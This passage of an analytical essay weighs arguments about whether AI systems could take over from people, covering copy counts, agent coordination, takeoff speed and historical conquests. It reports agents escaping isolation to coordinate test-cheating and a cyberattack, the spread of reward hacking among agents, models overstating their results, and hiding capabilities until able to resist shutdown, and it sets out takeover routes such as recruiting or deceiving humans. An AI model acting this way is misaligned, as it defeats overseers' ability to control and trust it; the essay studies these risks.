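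3. A population about as large as humanity, with similar skills and an economy of its own, could develop enough military technology to win if its members acted together.

The estimate behind the first step is in a footnote. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ of them per second. Dividing the first by the second gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

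The computing power used to train the system could thus run 317 million copies for a year each. The copies would equal 6.2% of the world's roughly 5.1 billion working-age people, within Karnofsky's range of "5-10%".

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on two inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing that human-level AI might need. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in that report's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the computing the report expected to be available to one project in 2036, the year of his example. Using the report's figure for either input reduces the result to 32 million copies, and using both reduces it to 3 million. Karnofsky answers that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies because training would need much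 more computing. However, needing more computing would also move the example to a later date.

The number of copies also depends on how long training takes. If training took only four months, the same chips could do three times as much work in a year as they did in training, enough to run 950 million copies at once.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run on the chips it had. AI models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and OpenAI's models were processing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure OpenAI would have 80 million AI workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million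 workers. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do well.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that can use tools and carry out tasks. They based the estimate on the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips can be made. The resulting chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion. Some of these chips do not exist yet, and delays in building data centres could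 postpone the use of others.

The table converts the estimates into full-time workers by counting hours, on the assumption that copies run day and night:

| Hardware | Copies at once | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP, spread over a year | 317 million | 1.3 billion |
| The computing that trained Grok 4, by the same formula | 160,000 | 670,000 |
| OpenAI's chips, October 2025 | – | 7 million |
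| World's AI chips through 2027, best models | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| The same chips, cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-thousandth of the 10³⁰ that Karnofsky assumed. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2030, six years earlier than in his example.

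Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run such a system, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, has held up well. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. To work as fast as a person on the software tasks, it would have needed between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so Karnofsky's figure is towards the high end. Companies own far more hardware than one training run uses, which is why the figures in the table's later rows are so much larger than those for Grok 4.

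The world's AI chips could therefore supply working hours equal to 3 to 14% of the working-age population by the end of 2027, close to Karnofsky's range and much sooner than he supposed. But the chips will not all belong to one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI computing in 2025. A company with a tenth of the chips could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents, or fewer if it were also training a new model. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that this capacity is rising quickly, though. It grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

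Karnofsky also assumes that each copy can do whatever a remote worker could, which counting hours does not test. In October 2025 Epoch AI wrote that people could still do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much computing the systems used. Li and Bye add that agents can be much faster than people but the quality of their work varies. On tasks they can do at all, models do better when they use more computing, so the first models to match top experts at everything might be too expensive to run as hundreds of millions of copies.

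### Whether copies act together

A large population is powerful only to the extent that its members act together. In a simple model, a population's power is its size times its members' ability times the share who act together. Under this model, 300 million copies of an AI system, of which 1% act together, are no stronger than 3 million copies that all act together.

Copies of one model have had the same training and tend to respond alike to the same situation, but that doesn't give them a common goal. For example, two copies that work for rival companies have opposite instructions, and each may follow its own.

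An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can nevertheless organise themselves without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

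Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so a general way of cheating the test would have helped them all. They split the search for one into projects. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others divided these up and passed them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR concludes that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

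METR's investigation relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these readers were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that nearly all the activity came from a single unreleased model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5%, and that the agents under investigation rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The findings are strong evidence that hundreds of copies can coordinate within days when they face the same obstacle, but much weaker evidence that they would share an aim such as taking control from people, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

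Agents can also come to behave alike without planning to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and only forbidden code could pass it. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

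Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because they take its acceptance as permission and partly because it shows them how to pass. The second reason could explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

The behaviour also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. When the honest agents kept quiet, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

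Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. So agents from several developers may not behave alike even when copies of one model do. The experiments covered only programming problems, and copying a neighbour's shortcut is very different from carrying out a joint plan. But they show that testing agents one at a time can fail to reveal how a thousand will behave together.

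### When more agents stop helping

Coordination takes effort even when everyone has the same goal. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, because they have to learn the work and talk to one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of adding AI agents levelled off or turned into a loss.

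How agents are organised also affects the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds that extra agents add less when a single agent is already good at the task, and that working in a team slows down jobs that require many tools. Errors spread more when no central agent checks the work. In July's incident, the coordinating agent reported "too many duplicate efforts", a common problem in large research groups.

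This weakens the second step of Karnofsky's argument, in which AI researchers multiply their own numbers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two factories with the same design make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test each improvement before starting on the next.

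In Trammell's model, effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them all at once. If a field can keep only 100,000 researchers usefully busy, 10 million AI copies will do no better than 100,000. Better simulators and coordination methods raise this limit, and if they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, it never holds research back. Nobody has yet measured how fast they improve. Trammell still expects automation to bring an explosion of technology, though perhaps a slower one.

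Human organisations have this problem too, and AI copies could well handle it better. New copies can start with everything an earlier one knew about a project, and can read each other's code and records without years of education. Identical copies might also need fewer managers than people do. An army of 300 million people would need tens of millions of officers, who would misunderstand each other and have rivalries.

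### Copies that think alike

If every copy of an AI system makes the same mistakes, a million copies may miss the same things a single copy would. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein, all with the same biases, might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Henrich's collective brain depends on people who think differently, so a population of copies may be a poor example of a collective brain.

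Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a skill changes per generation, −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where α is the loss from imperfect copying, β is the variation among learners and N is the number of learners. Software can copy a file perfectly, so α falls to zero and there is no minimum population below which a skill decays. But the gain still depends on β. If AI copies vary a tenth as much as people do, 300 million of them gain 2.0 units per generation, with human variation as the unit. A hundred people gain 5.2 units, before subtracting their losses from imperfect copying. The AI agents could still gain more over the same period, because their generations might last an hour, while a human generation lasts about 25 years.

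Trammell expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a neural network is much easier to retrain than a brain. Karnofsky does not directly address the objection that copies are too alike. He counts each copy as a separate skilled worker, so his estimate is too high for tasks that need new ideas. It is less affected for routine work, where employers want everyone to do the same thing correctly.

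Accumulating knowledge also requires agents to pass on what they learn. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, so a new copy does not automatically inherit an old one's experience. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the networks of 256 agents, the habit spread widely and then disappeared, as skills can in small island populations, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

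Written records can preserve more than this. The agents in July built on one another's findings for days, and the agent that set up their main channel gave its research to a successor. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) notes that agents can share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organisations. And if developers train the next model on its predecessors' work, what one population learned could be built into the next. Neither the July incident nor Vaid's experiments lasted long enough to test whether a society of agents keeps improving on what it inherits over many generations, which is what distinguished human culture.

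### Servers, power and human allies

One objection is that people can switch off the servers. AI systems depend on people for electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips. Much of the hardware is also in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would overcome it. They could recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and those people could rent servers and buy property in their own names. They could hide their activities inside the companies that run them. Or they could behave well until they had enough control over the economy, robots and weapons to resist a shutdown. He adds that a modest amount of property safe from shutdown could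 house a huge population of AI systems.

That last claim looks doubtful on current figures. In 2025 OpenAI ran the equivalent of 7 million workers on about 480,000 H100-type chips, or roughly 15 workers per chip. At that rate, 300 million workers would need about 20 million chips. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which draws about 1.1 gigawatts, has the computing power of about 700,000 such chips, according to Epoch AI. So 300 million workers would fill nearly 30 data centres of that size, which would be very hard to hide unless running costs fell much further. But 10,000 rented chips could run 150,000 workers, more than most large companies employ, and a customer renting that many chips would not seem unusual.

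Several conquests show why a secure base matters. Cortés had one in Cuba, but AI systems would start without one, since people control the computers they run on. They would be more like the Dutch in Taiwan, whose fort fell after a long siege. These cases support the view that people could rely on a shutdown.

History also supports Karnofsky, because rulers have often depended on the people they ruled. Spanish settlers in Mexico governed the farmers who fed them. The farmers could in principle have starved them out, but only if thousands of villages had acted at once and accepted great harm to themselves. People whose economy ran on AI labour would face a similar difficulty. Switching off the AI systems might also shut down hospitals and payments, and each country would have reason to let another go first.

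### A balance of power among AI systems

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, so no single one could win. If one group of systems turned against people, the others could help stop it. Karnofsky thinks this would work against a rogue company or country but would fail if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. In that case, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

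It is still unclear whether systems from different developers would coordinate in this way. The agents in the July incident all belonged to OpenAI and were mostly copies of one model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude reported the faulty test that other models exploited. This is some evidence for a balance of power, but the temptations were small, and systems with a real chance of taking control might behave differently.

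Large groups have sometimes stayed divided and sometimes united. For a century, Indian soldiers outnumbered the British troops they served beside but did not unite against them. Spain conquered Mexico because the Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs more than they feared the Spanish, and people might likewise find allies among AI systems. But divisions can end quickly, as the Mongols' feuds did under Genghis Khan.

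The Haitian Revolution is perhaps the closest precedent for a workforce overthrowing those who controlled it. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue had about 500,000 enslaved people and some 30,000 white colonists. The enslaved people rose that August, and after more than twelve years of war they founded independent Haiti. They had capable commanders such as Toussaint Louverture, France was in the middle of its own revolution, and yellow fever killed most of the army that Napoleon sent to retake the colony. In Jamaica, enslaved people also outnumbered white colonists by about ten to one, yet the great revolts of 1760 and 1831 failed. Because the ratios were similar in the two colonies, numbers alone cannot explain why only the revolt in Saint-Domingue succeeded.

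Optimists also expect warning signs early enough for people to act. Karnofsky expects warnings too, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions often start suddenly, once people see a chance that others will join them. He predicted scattered incidents in which AI systems would cause trouble and people would keep using the systems. The July attack fits that prediction so far. OpenAI learned a lot from it, but the number of agents at work has kept growing.

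## AI systems that are fewer but more capable

A few very capable systems would be much easier to hide than hundreds of millions of AI workers, which would fill dozens of large data centres. Even if each system needed a thousand times as much computing power as one of OpenAI's AI workers did in 2025, 10,000 rented chips could run 150 of them. A group that small could not win through the amount of work it did, so it would have to think of things that people could not, or use a modest lead to get people to work and fight for it.

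### Strategies that people could not foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They argue that it would win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner at chess can safely predict losing to the best program without knowing which moves it will play.

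Yudkowsky has long used the air conditioner to explain what facing a superintelligence would be like. Medieval craftsmen might have built one from a full set of plans, but the cold air would still have surprised them, because they did not know that a gas cools as it expands. Yudkowsky thinks people today understand biology and their own minds about as poorly, so a superintelligence could defeat them with something they had seen but not recognised as a weapon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who share this view also tend to think that technology favours attackers over defenders.

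In one story in the book, an AI system called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gets money and human helpers online, and eventually releases an engineered disease. People then give it more computing power in the hope that it will find a cure. Sable runs many copies of itself, so even this story depends partly on numbers.

The air conditioner is a less helpful example than it seems, because people learned how gases behave from centuries of experiments rather than by thought alone. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

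### A modest lead and human allies

Kokotajlo's argument requires much less of the AI system. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque had only somewhat better technology and strategy than their enemies, so he infers that an AI system could take over without anything like self-replicating nanobots. It might need no new machines, only better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda. In his later talk, he gave the example of a rifle that fires only when a camera calculates that the bullet will hit, which would let soldiers shoot accurately without putting their heads out of cover.

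Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people do most of the fighting and one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge, using the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. He thinks this could happen even in a world full of AI systems under human control, if one system were somewhat better than the rest.

In the discussion after the talk, one reader compared conquest to an epidemic. On this view, once an invader's advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Suppose, for example, that a country has 50 cities, each with a strength of 1,000, and a capital with a strength of 10,000. An invader beats any weaker opponent, and each victory adds a net 200 to its strength because new allies more than replace its losses. An invader that starts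 at 900 loses to the first city, but one that starts at 1,100 reaches 10,100 after 45 victories and takes the capital.

In this example, if just two cities had joined forces at the start, they would have stopped the stronger invader too. The invader also needed the defeated cities to be willing to fight for it.

### Whether AI has the conquistadors' other advantages

The conquistadors benefited from divided enemies, surprise, earlier experience and a safe base. AI systems would also face divided opponents. Governments compete for military power and companies compete for customers, so each has reason to accept help from AI systems that a rival might otherwise get. Rival governments might take advice from copies of the same model. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect direct Spanish rule, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. But a government that understands the danger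 may still accept the help if it expects its rival to.

Surprise would require an AI system to hide what it could do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's reasoning with a system that has an IQ of 200, doubling every six months, and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to spend a year seeming less able than it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which would make them easier to hide. However, an AI system would have to keep up the pretence in every test and in every copy, while Pizarro had to deceive Atahualpa only once. The agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in July 2026 left investigators a long written record.

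The comparison with the conquistadors is weaker on experience. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI system will have taken over a world before, but suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. Models have also read a great deal about how people gain power, including accounts of Cortés, and they are getting better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a player who loses a board game can start again, whereas people could retrain an AI system or shut it down after a failed takeover. People would also learn from the attempt, much as the Mapuche learned from fighting the Spaniards.

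AI systems would have no safe base like the one the Spaniards had in Cuba, because even a few systems hidden on rented chips would depend on people for electricity and new hardware. This dependence would also limit their use of disease. An epidemic would leave AI systems unharmed, as smallpox left most adult Spaniards, but it would kill the people who ran the power stations. Until machines could do that work, AI systems would depend on most of their human helpers surviving.

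### What human evolution predicts

How large a lead an AI system could gain depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky has often cited the rise of humans as evidence for sudden improvement. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. AI models have also grown in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. Yudkowsky thinks most such steps may bring modest gains until one makes an AI capable enough to take over.

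Alexander estimates how fast that would be by comparing AI research with animal evolution. Seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year. He admits that the comparison is forced, since the two histories need not run in proportion.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects faster growth too, but with more warning. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano predicts that it will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. He and Yudkowsky agree on much of what a superintelligence could do, but disagree mainly about what the world will look like just before one exists.

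Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at both, but those changes did not spread because they did little for chimpanzees' survival. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products and no sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but only because it had overlooked something obvious for years. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to find each simple improvement early and progress to be smoother.

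Yudkowsky answers that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power plants either, but brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He accepts that progress could look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability from the start, but doubts that this guarantees a gradual path. The AI researcher Richard Ngo adds that developers could also overlook a simple, powerful change if the whole field was looking in the wrong direction.

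Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Kokotajlo's essay, and the AI researcher Quintin Pope think that the jump came from culture. Pope points out that an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that knowledge dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a human brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while evolution makes one in that time. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlasts them, culture should advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. These figures are rough guesses, but the gap is so large that culture would still be faster even if they were badly wrong.

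On this account, human progress sped up because almost everything that animals learned had been lost in evolution, and culture let humans keep what they learned, a change that can happen only once. Pope sees no comparable gain available to AI, because AI developers don't discard a billion times more learning than they keep. Barnett adds that AI systems inherit human culture by training on what people have written. A system slightly better than people at using that knowledge would contribute to the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom employers could copy, and would have little reason to build a separate civilisation.

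One counter-reply is that the limits on human culture are largely biological. People age, sleep, die, forget and take decades to educate. Even if humans became dominant by accumulating knowledge, an AI system without these limits might accumulate it far faster than a civilisation can. Ngo also points out that small improvements in a mind can have large effects on culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for ten copyings on average, compared with 20 at 95%. Skills differ in difficulty, though, so not all of them would become easier to preserve at once.

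The historical evidence favours Barnett and Pope's view that culture caused the human jump, since people were much more powerful 10,000 years ago than 100,000 years earlier, with much the same brains. But Pope's claim that developers have already removed the waste is only partly true, because new copies of a model do not automatically inherit what earlier copies learned on the job. A good way for all copies to keep what each one learns could bring another jump, though probably a much smaller one than culture brought.

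Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems began to do most AI research or to collect their own training data. He expects this to be less abrupt than the start of human culture and easier to study as it happens. Christiano similarly expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it. Yudkowsky replies that we can learn little about faster minds from past growth rates. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

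### Power from tools and access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this debate gives intelligence too much credit. They say that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though their biology has changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who also use AI.

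Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They divide the path from there to disaster into two steps, in which greater capability first gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to people losing control. They want to block the first step. A system could have access only to the files and machines its job requires, and other programs could monitor it and stop it automatically if it crossed a set limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that an AI system cannot remove such outside limits just by improving its own design.

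Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation helps in chess, but elections depend partly on chance, and good human forecasters may already be close to the best possible score. Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution would have brought people near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes training, data and tools, and is not fixed by biology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made nearly the opposite prediction about persuasion, expecting AI to be superhuman at it "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

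Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for a system that starts with nothing than for one that people have given access to. Cortés had no lawful authority over Tlaxcala but gained influence there because he was useful, and companies have a similar reason to relax limits on a useful AI system. The July incident also suggests that external limits can fail, since hundreds of supposedly isolated agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although limits on access may be hardest to maintain there during a war.

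Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes related objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may spend a day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and from the systems that let strangers trade. If Bob were twice as clever, his technology would not be twice as good. He might just earn a larger share of what society already makes.

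The same reasoning applies to weapons. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. It needed that much work even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, was part of it. We should not expect an AI system somewhat more capable than von Neumann to outdo 100,000 people either.

Grace adds that AI systems may lack money, legal rights and trust. Their owners would normally receive the income from their work. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and chaos in the weather limits how far ahead anyone can forecast it. Grace thinks similar limits could apply to predicting or manipulating people, and notes that more intelligent humans do not have enormous advantages over others. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000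 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ.

That last comparison is weak evidence about systems far outside the human range, as Grace partly anticipates. Grace also concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and absorbing shared knowledge, so they could be more dangerous than their individual intelligence suggests. Legal rights may matter less than they seem, because a system could act through a person or company that had them. The Manhattan Project example is harder to answer, because most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which a few clever systems could not do without a large workforce of people or robots.

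Grace allows one important exception. If a mathematical problem is too hard for every living person, adding more people may not help, and the first AI system to solve it would surpass all of society even if it were only slightly better than the best mathematician. Four years after she wrote this, AI systems began to solve such problems regularly.

### Theorems and training methods

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that even approximate answers to certain problems are extremely hard to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.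 The same month, a system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They also support one of Yudkowsky's points, that a few able systems can sometimes do in days what a whole field failed to do in decades.

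Results in AI research have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, though their write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models came closer but already knew of the method. The full report (Owen, 2026) calls this early evidence, and the test covered only one human method.

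Other tests show a similar pattern. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps, without internet access. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record for quickly training an image classifier, a small task with a precise goal. Agents have done worse on open-ended projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, discusses a study in which agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

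An AI system can use a proof checker to find out within minutes whether each step of a formal proof is valid. A new training method may need hours of computing before it shows any benefit, and chance can make a bad method look good. The researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Prime Intellect found large differences between models at these stages. The slower and less reliable feedback in AI research probably explains much of the gap between AI's results there and in mathematics.

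The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because some of the proofs came from unreleased models that may have been stronger than the ones Epoch tested. Companies also rarely report the theorems their systems fail to prove, whereas Epoch chose its problem before it knew the result. And AI already does a large share of ordinary AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

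### Tasks that need trials in the physical world

Training experiments need only chips. Most new weapons, medicines and machines also need trials on real materials, living things or people:

| Task | How a system learns whether its idea works | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Proof checker | Computing |
| Attacking software | Tries it on a copy, then on the target | Access, and the risk of alerting defenders |
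| Improving AI training | Runs experiments on chips | Computing, and noisy results |
| Designing a drug or disease | Tests cells, animals or people | Growth of cells and course of the illness |
| Building a weapon, robot or chip factory | Makes it and tests it | Materials, machines and workers |
| Winning allies | Approaches people and sees what they do | Human reactions, and the risk of exposure |

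Simulations can replace some of these trials, but only if they include the right physics. The newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents had to measure how heat moves through an unknown material. They had a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and they could design four more experiments. In some cases, the simulator secretly left out part of the physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 dealt with this reliably at their default settings. The best models can therefore notice that a simulator is wrong, but they need real measurements to do so.

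Faster thinking saves only the time spent thinking. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, six for thinking and four for physical trials. A mind a million times as fast would still need about four years. If it also designed better experiments and needed only a quarter of the trials, it would finish in about one year. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how many trials a better mind can skip, and the theorems of 2026 provide little evidence about that.

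The atomic bomb is an example of both possibilities. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design, because its physicists were sure it would work. But their confidence rested on years of measurements, and enriching the uranium took enormous factories. The United States did test the more complicated plutonium design before using it on Nagasaki.

The kind of takeover Kokotajlo describes would need fewer physical trials than developing a new weapon would, because it relies on software, persuasion, and people who already have factories and armies. Its main trials would be attempts to win those people over. Cortés could learn from each city he approached, but an AI system that approached the wrong general might reveal its plan to everyone.
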